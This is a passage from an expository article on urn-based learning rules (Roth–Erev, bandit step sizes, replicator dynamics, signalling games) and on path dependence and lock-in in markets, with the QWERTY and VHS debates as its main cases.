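An urn can also model learning. Each colour stands for an action, and after each draw the learner adds as many balls of that colour as the action has just earned. The chance of choosing an action is then proportional to its total payoff so far, counting the starting balls as earnings. Psychologists call this the law of effect, a hypothesis more than a century old, or Richard Herrnstein's matching law. Economists mostly call it the Roth–Erev rule, after Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, who applied it to a variety of economic games in 1995. The learner only needs to remember past payoffs and doesn't even need to know that there are other players.

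### Two options with different success rates

Suppose two options succeed with probabilities p and q, where p is greater than q. A success adds one ball of the chosen option's colour, and a failure adds none. Drawing the better option therefore adds p balls on average, and drawing the worse one adds q. As in other urns with unequal additions and no mixing, the better option's share almost surely tends to 1. If p and q are equal, the learner acquires a lasting preference between two equally good options by chance.

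The rule is safe but slow. If the two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, a large urn that starts evenly split has to grow about 300,000-fold before the learner chooses the better option 90% of the time.

A learner could try to speed this up with larger steps. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, worked out how large the steps can be before the learner risks settling on the worse option. In their example, investors divide a fund between two traders and check one trader a day, choosing each with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If the trader has done well, the investors move a fraction γ_n of the other trader's money to the one they checked. Otherwise they change nothing.

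Let the fraction on day n be γ_n = C/(n + C). The investors then have zero probability of ending up with the worse trader if and only if C is at most 1/q, where q is the worse trader's success rate. (Pemantle's survey gives the condition as C < 1/p, with the better trader's rate, but the original theorem uses the worse trader's.)

The threshold comes from the case where the investors happen to check only the worse trader. That trader succeeds on a fraction q of days, so the better trader's share of the fund shrinks like n^(−Cq). The chance of checking the better trader on day n equals this share. If Cq is greater than 1, these chances have a finite sum, and the investors may never check the better trader again. If Cq is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and they will eventually check the better trader again. C = 1 is therefore safe whatever the success rates. If the steps shrink more slowly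 than 1/n, as with 1/√n, there is always some chance that the investors end up with the worse trader.

The Roth–Erev urn lies exactly on this threshold. When the learner almost always chooses the worse option, the urn gains about q balls per trial, so it holds about qn balls after n trials. A success then moves the share by about 1/(qn), which corresponds to C = 1/q.

### Steps that never shrink

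With a constant step γ, the investors still settle on one trader, but it may be the worse one. If the traders' success rates are 60% and 50%, their shares start even, and γ is 0.1, a diffusion approximation gives about a 14% chance of settling on the worse trader. The drift alone would raise the better trader's share from 50% to 90% in only about 220 days. With γ at 0.01, this takes ten times as long, but the chance of settling on the worse trader falls to less than one in a million. Lamberton and colleagues prove that this chance tends to zero as γ does.

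A constant-step learner never settles if failures count as well as successes. Pemantle describes a family of such models from psychology, in which a person repeatedly predicts whether a lamp will flash. After a correct prediction, the chance of making the same prediction again rises by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1, and after a wrong one it falls by a fixed fraction. If this rule is applied to the two traders with all the fractions set at 0.1, the better trader's share keeps moving around an average of 56%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Early results have no lasting influence because each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth.

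L. J. Wei and S. Durham proposed an urn with a similar balance for clinical trials in 1978. The colour of the ball drawn decides which treatment the next patient gets. After a success, the urn gains α balls of that colour and a smaller number β of the other. After a failure, the two numbers change places. Both colours keep gaining balls, so the share tends to a fixed value between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the better treatment's limiting share is

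(1 − q)/((1 − p) + (1 − q)).

With success rates of 60% and 50%, the share of patients getting the better treatment is again 56%, but now the fluctuations shrink toward zero as the urn grows. Doctors cannot predict the next treatment, whereas they could if the trial alternated between the two. But 44% of patients keep getting the worse treatment, however clear the evidence against it becomes.

A trial that adds a ball only after a success avoids this. Hopkins and Posch (2003) point out in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that Durham, Flournoy and Li proposed such a trial in 1998 and that its urn follows exactly the Roth–Erev rule.

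| Rule, with success rates of 60% and 50% | Long-run chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| Roth–Erev urn | 100% |
| Steps C/(n + C), with C at most 2 | 100% |
| Steps C/(n + C), with C above 2 | 100% in some runs, 0% in others |
| Constant steps of 0.1, successes only | 100% in about 86% of runs, 0% in the rest |
| Constant steps of 0.1, failures count too | moves around 56% |
| Wei–Durham urn, α = 1 and β = 0 | 56% |

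### Two learners and the replicator equation

When two players repeat a game, each draws actions from their own urn. The payoff from an action depends on what the other player draws, so neither player faces fixed odds.

Suppose a player's urn holds Q balls. Action j has share x_j and earns u_j on average against the other player's current mix of actions. The player's overall average payoff is ū = x_1 u_1 + x_2 u_2 + …. In a large urn, drawing j raises its share by about u_j(1 − x_j)/Q, and drawing another action k lowers j's share by about u_k x_j/Q. Weighting each change by its probability gives an average change of

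x_j(u_j − ū)/Q.

An action therefore gains share when it earns more than the player's average. Apart from the factor 1/Q, this is the replicator equation, dx_j/dt = x_j(u_j − ū), which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 to describe evolution. In their model, x_j is the fraction of the population of type j, and u_j is that type's reproductive success.

The factor 1/Q matters when the players earn different amounts. Each player's Q is the total of that player's past payoffs, so a player who earns more takes smaller steps. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes Roth–Erev learning as the replicator equation with a separate speed for each player. In the long run, Q is about n times the player's average payoff, ū. This leads to the biologist John Maynard Smith's version of the equation, which divides each player's changes by ū.

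A single urn can also follow the replicator equation if its balls represent a population. Pemantle describes an urn studied by Sebastian Schreiber, in which each step picks two balls at random and adds balls of the first one's colour. The number added depends on how well the first ball's type does against the second's. Schreiber applied the model to side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three colours that compete for females as in rock-paper-scissors. In six years of field data, the three types rose and fell in a cycle. The urn predicts cycles at first and then convergence to an even mix.

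### Which equilibria the players can reach

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The replicator equation comes to rest at every Nash equilibrium, but also at many other points. For example, if each player uses only one action, nothing changes, however bad the actions are, because an action with no balls cannot gain any. The noise also disappears at these points, so the general theorem that rules out unstable limits does not cover them. According to Hopkins and Posch, several earlier papers applied the theorem to these points anyway and reached correct conclusions by invalid proofs.

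Hopkins and Posch gave a correct proof that, if payoffs are positive and bounded and every action starts with some balls, Roth–Erev learning has zero probability of converging to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Under the same conditions, it also has zero probability of converging to a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under Maynard Smith's version of the equation, meaning that some small deviations from the equilibrium grow exponentially.

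Their argument for the first result begins by showing that a player almost surely chooses every action infinitely often. If no payoff exceeds M, the urn gains at most M balls per round, so the chance of choosing any given action in round n is at least a constant multiple of 1/n, and these chances have an infinite sum. Now suppose play approached a point where an action's share was zero but the action would earn more than the player's average. Once that action had enough balls, the reciprocal of its share would fall on average from round to round. A positive quantity that falls on average almost surely does not grow to infinity, so the action's share almost surely does not tend to zero.

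As with the two traders, the outcome depends on the step size. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a version of the rule that rescales each urn after round n so that it holds Cn balls. If C is less than 1, a player can get stuck with the worse action even in a game where one action pays 2 and the other pays 1, whatever the opponent does. During a long run of the worse action, the better action's share of the urn falls like n^(−1/C), which is fast enough that the player may never draw it again.

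Hopkins and Posch prove that in two-player games where the players' interests coincide, Roth–Erev learners almost surely reach an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. These games often have several such equilibria, in which case the same players can reach different ones in different runs.

Games of pure conflict, in which two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, are harder. Alan Beggs's *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (2005) shows that if both players use the Roth–Erev rule, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game, the amount each can guarantee by playing well. Their strategies also converge if the game has a unique equilibrium and either each player uses a single action in that equilibrium or each has only two actions to choose from. In any game, the rule eliminates actions that are always worse than some alternative, then actions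 that become always worse once those are gone, and so on.

*Preference graphs* (2025) notes that the standard replicator equation need not approach an equilibrium, even in zero-sum games. Beggs's result therefore depends on the players' separate learning speeds. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant, or adding a constant to them, can change those speeds, so Hopkins and Posch could not extend the result to games that become zero-sum only after payoffs are adjusted in this way, even when each player has only two actions.

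### Learning a code by accident

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to ask how individuals could create a common language. In the simplest one, a fair coin picks state 1 or state 2. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or 2. Both players win if the act matches the state. There are two perfect codes, one in which A means 1 and B means 2, and one with the meanings swapped. If the players could talk beforehand, they would simply agree on one.

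In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied players who cannot talk and learn from urns instead. The sender has one urn for each state, with balls marked A and B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, with balls marked 1 and 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. After a win, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from. After a loss, the urns stay as they are.

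At first the players win half the time. Suppose the first win comes from state 1, signal A and act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls marked 1 and one marked 2. The chance of winning the next round rises only slightly, to 37/72, or about 51.4%.

Argiento and colleagues nevertheless prove that the fraction of rounds won almost surely tends to 1. Each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. The codes are equally good, so only luck in the draws and in the coin decides which one becomes the convention.

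This may seem surprising, since each player follows the proportional rule that gives the Pólya urn its random limit. But a ball enters an urn only when the *other* player's draw fits. Suppose that in all four urns a share s of the balls belongs to the first code. Both players draw from the first code with probability s², and both draw from the second with probability (1 − s)². After a win, the new balls therefore belong to the first code with probability

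s²/(s² + (1 − s)²).

This is the urn function of a single urn whose feedback function is k². At s = 60%, the first code gets the new balls in 69% of wins. The even split is unstable and the leading code's share tends to 1, even though neither player picks the more common ball more often than its share.

The full proof cannot assume that the four urns stay alike. It follows the difference

D = x_1A x_2B − x_1B x_2A,

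where x_1A, for instance, is the share of the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1. When D is zero, the signals carry no information about the state and the players win half the time. The drift pushes D away from zero on either side. Noise prevents the process from converging to the points with D = 0 where all the urns remain active. Points where one state or signal has dropped out need separate treatment, because the noise vanishes there, and Argiento and colleagues exclude them by comparing the process with an ordinary Pólya urn, whose limit is never 0 or 1.

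Mistakes never stop completely. Each urn keeps at least one ball of the wrong kind, so after n rounds the chance of an error is still at least about 4/n. Between the thousandth round and the millionth, players with an established code will make at least about 28 mistakes.

### More states and unequal odds

With three states, three signals and three acts, the players may settle on a flawed code. The sender might use signal A for both state 1 and state 2, and use B and C interchangeably for state 3. The receiver then always gets state 3 right but must guess between the other two, so the players win only two thirds of the time. Argiento and colleagues saw such codes in simulations, but learning was so slow that they doubted whether the codes could last. They left the question open.

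Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, showed that for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, the chance of winning rises on average and almost surely converges. A code can be drawn as a graph, with a line between every state and signal that remain associated in the long run. In a code that can last, a signal may have several states, or a state several signals, but no line may connect a state with several signals to a signal with several states. Every code that meets this condition and leaves no state or signal unused emerges with positive probability.

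With two states and two signals, only the two perfect codes meet the condition. With three of each, the flawed code above does too, and the players cannot easily repair it. To stop using signal A for two states, the sender would have to start using B for state 2, but the receiver has learned to answer B with act 3, so the attempt almost always earns nothing.

Even in the two-state game, a code may fail to develop if one state is more likely than the other. In some simulations by Argiento and colleagues, the receiver came to ignore the signal and always chose the act that suited the more likely state. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, this choice succeeds in 90% of rounds. The receiver would gain by choosing act 2 after signal A only if A came from state 2 more often than from state 1, so the sender would have to be more than nine times as likely to send A in state 2 as in state 1. A slight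 early difference in how the sender uses the signals is therefore not enough to start a code, as it is when the states are equally likely. Argiento and colleagues suggest that some disturbance may have to be added to the learning rule for a code to develop in such cases.

Researchers still use the rule in more elaborate games. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls it common to start every option with a weight of 1 and choose options in proportion to their accumulated reward.

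### Learning whom to meet

So far the players have had fixed partners. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle let players learn whom to meet. Each player has an urn with one colour for every other player, draws a ball to decide whom to visit, and adds balls according to the payoff.

If every visit earns the visitor 1 and the host nothing, each player's choices follow an independent Pólya urn. Ten players who start out indifferent then develop lasting preferences for certain companions, even though every visit earns the same. If old weights lose a tenth of their value each round, an urn's total weight approaches 10, and each visit updates the shares with a constant step size of 0.1. Each player then eventually visits only one companion.

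Skyrms and Pemantle then had the players play a stag hunt when they met, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunting stag earns a player 1 if the other also hunts stag, and nothing if the other hunts hare. Hunting hare earns 0.75 whatever the other does. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare.

Hunting stag is better for everyone if all do it, but it is the better choice only for a player who meets other stag hunters more than 75% of the time. Game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium, because a player loses more by wrongly choosing stag (0.75) than by wrongly choosing hare (0.25). In general, let a be each player's payoff when both hunt stag and b when both hunt hare, and let c and d be the payoffs of a stag hunter and a hare hunter who meet each other. Hare hunting is risk-dominant when b − c is greater than a − d. (Pemantle's survey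 prints this inequality reversed.) An earlier theorem by Kandori, Mailath and Rob predicts that a population whose members meet at random and occasionally make mistakes will spend nearly all its time hunting hare.

Learning whom to meet can change that. Suppose first that nobody changes strategy, and that after each visit the visitor and the host each add their own payoff to their weight for the other. Skyrms and Pemantle prove that stag hunters end up visiting only stag hunters, and hare hunters only hare hunters. A stag hunter earns nothing with a hare hunter, so that weight never grows. A hare hunter earns 0.75 with anyone, but stag hunters stop visiting, while visits from other hare hunters add to the weights between them. After the groups have separated, stag hunters earn 1 per visit and hare hunters earn 0.75.

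In each of 1,000 simulated rounds, each player also had a fixed probability of switching to whichever strategy had done best in the previous round. At a switching probability of 10%, everyone ended up hunting hare in 78% of runs and stag in 22%. At 1%, everyone ended up hunting hare in 29% of runs and stag in 71%. When players switch quickly, most choose a strategy while meetings are still close to random, and hare hunting usually does better then. Slower switching gives the stag hunters time to find one another first.

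The starting weights mattered even more. When every weight started at 1,000 instead of 1, fewer than 1% of runs ended with everyone hunting stag, at either rate of switching. As in any urn that starts with many balls, the first few hundred draws barely changed the shares, and the players were still meeting almost at random when they settled on a strategy.

### How well the rule fits people

Experiments give the Roth–Erev rule moderate support. Hopkins and Posch say that learning models of this kind have had considerable success in explaining how people behave in economic experiments. Pemantle reviews a wider literature, including studies of pigeons and rats, and calls the results mixed because a model that fits one experiment often fails to fit the next. Herrnstein found that the simplest alternative, learning which option is best and then sticking to it, does not describe most cases.

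Some of the best evidence for the rule comes from people with impaired decision-making. When Busemeyer and Stout compared several models of choices made by people with Huntington's disease, a model of the Roth–Erev type consistently fitted best. This suggests the rule may describe simple, habitual choices better than deliberate ones, though a single condition is a narrow basis for that conclusion.

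The rule also predicts that adding the same amount to every payoff greatly slows learning, which seems implausible for any person. Suppose one option always pays 2 and another always pays 1. The worse option's share halves each time the urn grows fourfold. If an experimenter adds 100 to both payoffs, the difference between them is unchanged, but the urn now has to grow by a factor of 2^102, or about 5 × 10^30, to halve that share. A learner who started out indifferent would show practically no preference after a lifetime of trials. Anyone who applies the rule to people therefore has to decide which payoff counts as zero, which the rule does not specify.

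## Path dependence and lock-in in markets

Buyers in a market can reinforce one another's choices if a product becomes more useful or cheaper to make as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a particular track gauge when more connecting lines use it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, argued that small chance events can then lock a market in to one technology, which need not be the best one. The mathematics is not in doubt, but economists still disagree about whether any real market has ended up with an inferior technology in this way. Much of the debate has been about the typewriter keyboard.

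### Arthur's adoption model

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose once and never switch. R-buyers naturally prefer A and S-buyers naturally prefer B, and each arrival is equally likely to be either type. Each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Suppose the values are as follows.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
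|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | 20, plus 2 for each earlier sale of A | 11, plus 2 for each earlier sale of B |
| S-buyer | 10, plus 2 for each earlier sale of A | 15, plus 2 for each earlier sale of B |

At first, all buyers choose their favourite. Each sale adds 2 to a product's value for later buyers. S-buyers initially value B at 5 more than A, so they switch to A once it leads by three sales. R-buyers initially value A at 9 more than B, so they switch to B once it leads by five. If the first five buyers are R, S, R, R and R, then A has four sales and B has one. The next S-buyer values A at 18 and B at 17, and buys A. Every later buyer does the same, and A's advantage grows by 2 with each sale.

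Until one technology reaches its threshold, each sale raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The lead reaches +3 before −5 with probability 5/8, and the contest lasts 15 sales on average. After that, one technology almost surely gets every sale, which is a strong monopoly. If 60% of arrivals are R-buyers, A's chance of winning rises to about 90%. The web page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the same whole-number thresholds, but its formula for A's chance when both types are equally common actually gives B's.

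The thresholds are numbers of sales, not market shares. Each sale adds the same value however many came before, so a lead of three sales wins the market for A whenever it occurs. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, a lead of three balls matters less as the urn grows.

### Unpredictable, inflexible and possibly inefficient

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of the paper, Arthur compares this market with two others. If earlier sales make no difference, R-buyers always choose A, S-buyers always choose B, and the shares tend to one half. If each sale makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, buyers turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, and the shares again tend to one half. Someone who knows everything except the order in which buyers arrive can forecast the shares in both markets, with an error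 that tends to zero. With increasing returns, the same observer knows only that one technology will win and how likely each is to do so. Arthur calls such a market unpredictable, although anyone who knew the order of arrival could name the winner in advance.

Arthur calls a market inflexible if a very small permanent subsidy or tax can no longer change any sale. Once A leads by ten in the example, it is worth 15 more than B to an S-buyer and 29 more to an R-buyer. A subsidy of 5 for B changes no sales. A subsidy of 30 makes every buyer choose B, and after eight sales A's lead is down to two and either product can win again. Large interventions still work, but they cost more as the lead grows. Giving away one copy of A before the first sale raises its chance of winning from 5/8 to 3/4.

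The outcome can also be inefficient. Suppose that all buyers are alike, that A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, and that B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever buys B. The first ten buyers get 145 in total, but would have got 215 if they had all chosen B. Yet no buyer made a mistake. The first would have got 2 less by choosing B, and all the gains would have gone to later buyers, who would then have chosen B too.

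This result depends on Arthur's assumptions that both technologies are open to all and that no one sets their prices strategically. An owner of B who knew these numbers could pay the first buyer 3 to take it and recover the money from later buyers. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this one of their main objections. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their complaint about a "sterile model of competition" that leaves out guarantees, rental markets, loss-leader pricing and advertising.

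Buyers' foresight is a less reliable remedy. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later buyers will do can make lock-in worse. S-buyers who expect A to win may choose it before it leads by three.

### Urns as markets

Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, modelled markets with a general urn function instead of two thresholds. The balls can stand for firms and the colours for the regions where they settle. A region that gets a good start by chance becomes more attractive to the next firm. An industry may end up divided between regions, since a stable point can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The paper calls the process ergodic if there is only one stable point, because early accidents then have no lasting effect. If there are several, early accidents help to select one, and the process is non-ergodic.

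A firm's pricing can also produce a divided market. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994) considers firms that cut their prices until they reach a target share and then raise them to profit. The price cuts reinforce early sales, but above the target the higher price drives buyers to the rival. The drift in the leader's share can then turn from positive to negative well below 100%, which leaves the leader with a lasting majority but no monopoly.

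### Which part of the past matters

The economic historian Paul David, known for his work on the keyboard, called a random process path-dependent if its long-run distribution is a function of its own history (quoted in Brenner and zu Jeddeloh, 2023, *Path dependence in an evolving system*). Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, thought the term had become a trendy way of saying that history matters, and used urns to distinguish several meanings.

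Page distinguishes outcome-dependent processes, in which the past affects what happens in a given period, from equilibrium-dependent ones, in which the past affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. Page also classifies processes by which features of the past matter. If the next outcome depends on how often each result has occurred but not on the order, the process is "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". Page calls a process path-dependent only if the order can matter too, and early path-dependent if nothing after some fixed time matters.

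| Urn | What the next draw depends on | Does the long-run share depend on history? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | nothing in the past | no |
| Each draw adds a ball of the other colour | numbers of past draws | no |
| Pólya urn | numbers of past draws | yes |
| Additions that double | order of past draws | yes |
| The colour not drawn first is removed | the first draw | yes |

The Pólya urn is equilibrium-dependent but, in Page's terms, only phat-dependent, because the chance of drawing red depends on the number of red balls and not on when they were added. David's *Path dependence* counts the same urn as path-dependent. Page and David agree on how the urn behaves but define the term differently.

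Page also writes that the urn with doubling additions does not converge to any fixed probability, but each color's share is a martingale and almost surely tends to 0 or 1.

Arthur's adoption model is phat-dependent too, because each sale depends only on the type of buyer and the numbers sold so far, not on the order of those sales. But the order in which buyers arrive matters. If three R-buyers come first and five S-buyers follow, all eight choose A. If the five S-buyers come first, all eight choose B.

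### Are increasing returns enough?

Page defines increasing returns in an urn to mean that drawing a colour raises its chance on the next draw. Increasing returns in this sense are not enough to make the long-run outcome depend on history. In an urn where each red draw adds eleven red balls and each black draw adds ten black balls, both colours have increasing returns, but red always predominates in the end because its returns are stronger.

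Path dependence does not require increasing returns. One of Page's urns starts with a ball of each of four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add balls of each other. Every draw therefore lowers the chance of repeating that colour. But if we paint the red balls maroon and the green balls brown, we get an ordinary Pólya urn, so the combined share of red and maroon has a random limit. Different outcomes that support one another can therefore have the same long-run effect as one that supports itself.

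Page thinks economists have looked too much at how sales of a product help that product and too little at how they hurt its rivals. Suppose five people value a typewriter of either layout at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 when nobody owns one, and each sale of a layout adds 2 to everyone's value for it. At a price of 5, three people buy immediately, which raises the value enough for the other two to buy. If people are happy to own one of each, all five eventually own both layouts, whichever sold first. The order of sales affects the final result only if buying one typewriter makes the other less valuable to the buyer. An urn has this rivalry built in because the colors' shares must add up to 1.

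The early car market shows how hard it is to apply these distinctions. Arthur argues that petrol gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that steam might have proved preferable with equal development. Page thinks petrol would beat both steam and electricity almost every time if history were rerun, because people could carry petrol in a can and most Americans lived in the country, where the electricity supply did not reach. Both accounts include increasing returns, but they differ over whether the rivals' returns were close enough for chance to decide the winner, and a single history of the car cannot settle that.

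### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes and his backer James Densmore had developed a keyboard close to the present one by 1873, and Remington began selling their machine the next year. In 1985 David argued that this layout had become locked in. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, sets out the three conditions behind the argument. A typist's training had to match the machine. A common layout made typists cheaper to train and easier to employ. And a typist who had learned one layout could not easily unlearn it.

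David's argument is strongest on why the layout lasted. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring typebars, the metal strips that carry the letters, rose in quick succession. That problem is gone, but the layout designed around it has survived several generations of typewriters and the move to computers. Employers had good reason to buy machines with the layout typists already knew, which in turn gave new typists good reason to learn it.

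In 1990 Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the claim that QWERTY had beaten a clearly better keyboard, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. Arthur had described Dvorak as reportedly 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis cited three ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and concluded that Dvorak had no clear advantage. Kay replied that a keyboard that was even a few per cent faster should win in a competitive market unless something stops people from changing.

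The time needed to retrain may be enough to keep experienced typists from switching layouts. If a typist loses 100 hours of work learning a new layout, a 5% gain in speed takes 2,000 hours of typing to make up the loss, so staying with QWERTY may be the right choice. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so their obstacle has to be the machines and lessons that everyone else uses.

In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early events decide the outcome but do no harm, as when a country could equally well drive on the left or the right. In the second, the outcome proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people could have known about a better alternative that was worth its cost, but the market failed to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two occur, but they regarded only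 the third as a market failure and saw no convincing example of it.

The inefficiency Arthur describes as possible can be of the second or third degree. In the example where ten buyers get 145 instead of 215, the first buyer's choice is a regrettable accident, and so second-degree, if no one could have foreseen how fast B would improve. It is a third-degree failure if someone did know and there was an affordable way to pay the first buyer to choose B.

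### Was the layout an accident?

Later work has examined why Sholes and Densmore chose this arrangement. The typebars hung in a circle that alternated between two rows of keys, so letters side by side in a row, such as E and R, had another typebar between them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) report how often pairs of letters with neighbouring typebars occur in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. There are 146 cases with QWERTY, while the Dvorak layout on the same machine would have 2,358 and an alphabetical keyboard even more. QWERTY was a very good layout for Sholes's machine, and Dvorak would have been a poor choice.

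This is strong evidence against a random layout, but it does not establish how the inventors arrived at the one they used. Galbraith and Kay went through some six hundred letters, patent applications and other papers and found only a few minor references to the keyboard. In November 1872 Densmore wrote that a change in the layout "makes but little or no difference", although it was better to have all the machines alike. Galbraith and Kay think the partners wrote so little about the layout because they were protecting a trade secret, but the partners might equally have thought it a minor matter. Researchers quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction* say instead that telegraph operators shaped the keyboard. In American Morse code, Z was easy to confuse with SE, so an operator would have wanted S close to both Z and E.

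Kay also examined the story that the inventors put all the letters of "typewriter" in the top row to help salesmen. The word has seven different letters, and the top row has room for ten of the 26. If the 26 letters were placed at random, all seven would land in that row about once in 5,500 tries. Again, this rules out random placement but little else. Someone who looks for a striking word after seeing the keyboard has many chances to find one, and the inventors had other reasons to move letters around.

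In 2013 Kay published a fuller version of the argument as *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*. Those who replied included Arthur, who observed that QWERTY had become part of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. The management scholar Jean-Philippe Vergne distinguished the theory from its most famous example in the title of his reply, *QWERTY Is Dead; Long Live Path Dependence*. Margolis suggested trying the method on French and German texts. Kay did so in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* and found that the foreign variants were also highly efficient.

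In the 2011 paper, Kay counted the typebar result as strong support for David and Arthur, because it tied a lasting standard to the temporary problems of one machine. But by 2025, Galbraith and Kay were using the same result to argue that QWERTY should no longer serve as an example of path dependence. The result does undermine the idea that the layout began as an accident, but it doesn't show whether the layout outlived its purpose because of increasing returns.

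The record shows only that a layout suited to the machines of the 1870s became the standard and remained so after the machines changed. Nobody has shown that a much better layout was available and worth switching to, as third-degree path dependence requires. Given the modest gains in the typing studies, new typists could be losing a little, and that loss may add up over many years. But a small loss is far from evidence that chance led the market to a bad layout.

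### VHS and Betamax

Video recorders are the other standard example. As more people bought VHS machines, more films came out on VHS, which attracted more buyers and left Betamax owners with relatively fewer titles. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* states as fact that the inferior format won. Liebowitz and Margolis disagreed. The first Betamax tapes, they pointed out, ran for only one hour, while VHS tapes ran for two, enough for most films, and they argued that picture quality differed little.

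Betamax also went on sale first, in 1975, but its early sales lead did not stop VHS from overtaking it. Longer playing time can explain how VHS got ahead, and the growing choice of films may well have then driven Betamax out of the market. In that case, increasing returns would have reinforced a lead that did not arise by chance, much as in Page's account of the petrol car.

### How a lead can end

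In Arthur's model, lock-in is permanent because popularity keeps adding value without limit. Suppose instead that sales can add at most 8 to the value of either technology, with everything else as in the first example. R-buyers never switch from A, because their preference for it is worth 9. S-buyers switch to A only if it gets far ahead before B has made two sales, which happens in 7 cases out of 32, or about 22%. In all other cases both types keep buying their favourites, and each technology's share tends to one half. If popularity could add at most 4, no S-buyer would ever switch, and B would always keep its niche. Arthur gives a real example from cotton spinning, where ring spindles were more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton, and the older mule spindles shared the market with them into the 1920s.

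Buyers who ignore popularity can have a similar effect. If each newcomer consults three earlier buyers, any lead fades when more than one in six newcomers go against the majority. With fewer, a lasting majority forms, but this may take a long time. Franchini and Balzan show that the chance of finding the market between its two lasting divisions falls only as a power of the number of customers. When 90% follow the majority, the slope of the urn function at the even split is 1.2, which makes the power 0.2. The number of customers must then grow 32-fold to halve the chance that the market is still between, say, 40% and 60%. An undecided market is therefore weak evidence that lock-in won't happen.

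In an urn, past sales stay forever, but real users replace what they own and can switch products. Page stresses a theorem that if a process has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and can get from every state to every other, its long-run distribution cannot depend on history. A market with a fixed number of users meets these conditions if anyone may choose either product when replacing the old one, so no lead in such a market can last forever.

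But lock-in can last for practical purposes. Suppose that one randomly chosen user at a time buys again, taking the more popular of two products with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. If ten users all start with the same product, the two products first have equal numbers of users after about 1,800 purchases on average. With a hundred users, this takes about 5 × 10^23 purchases. The theorem rules out permanent lock-in in both markets, but the lead would change within a human lifetime only in the smaller one.

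Most reversals in practice come from something new. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh point out that definitions based on a fixed set of possible outcomes do not fit markets such as word processors, where new versions keep appearing and nobody returns to the old ones. In *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016), the better alternative gains share according to the replicator equation, but each alternative also improves through innovation, with diminishing gains. These improvements can reverse a drift towards monopoly under some conditions. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* cites Facebook against Myspace, and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista, as examples of firms that got ahead and locked in the market. Both firms started behind established rivals, so these are also examples of early leads that did not last.

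Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2017), in *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, tried to fit an urn to such a reversal. Steamships dominated merchant fleets in 1925, although an average-sized motor ship burned 15 tons of fuel a day against 30 for an oil-burning steamer. Motor ships later took over, and their share of the fleet rose from 25% to 50% in 8 years in Finland and 18 in Norway. In the model, owners scrap ships after 30 years, and buyers of new ones follow the majority in a sample. The urn starts evenly divided because it represents new buyers' choices and not the existing fleet, so steam's large lead in ships already at sea does not influence the first orders. With that assumption, the model can reproduce how a new technology spreads through a fleet as old ships retire, but it does not explain how the new technology overcame the old one's advantage.

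## Experiments on whether early success lasts

Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, which went on to sell millions of copies. It may have succeeded because readers wanted exactly this book, or because it had a lucky start. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine finding out by going back to the day of publication and rerunning history several times. If the book succeeded every time, its own qualities would explain its success, but if it succeeded only sometimes, chance must have played a part.

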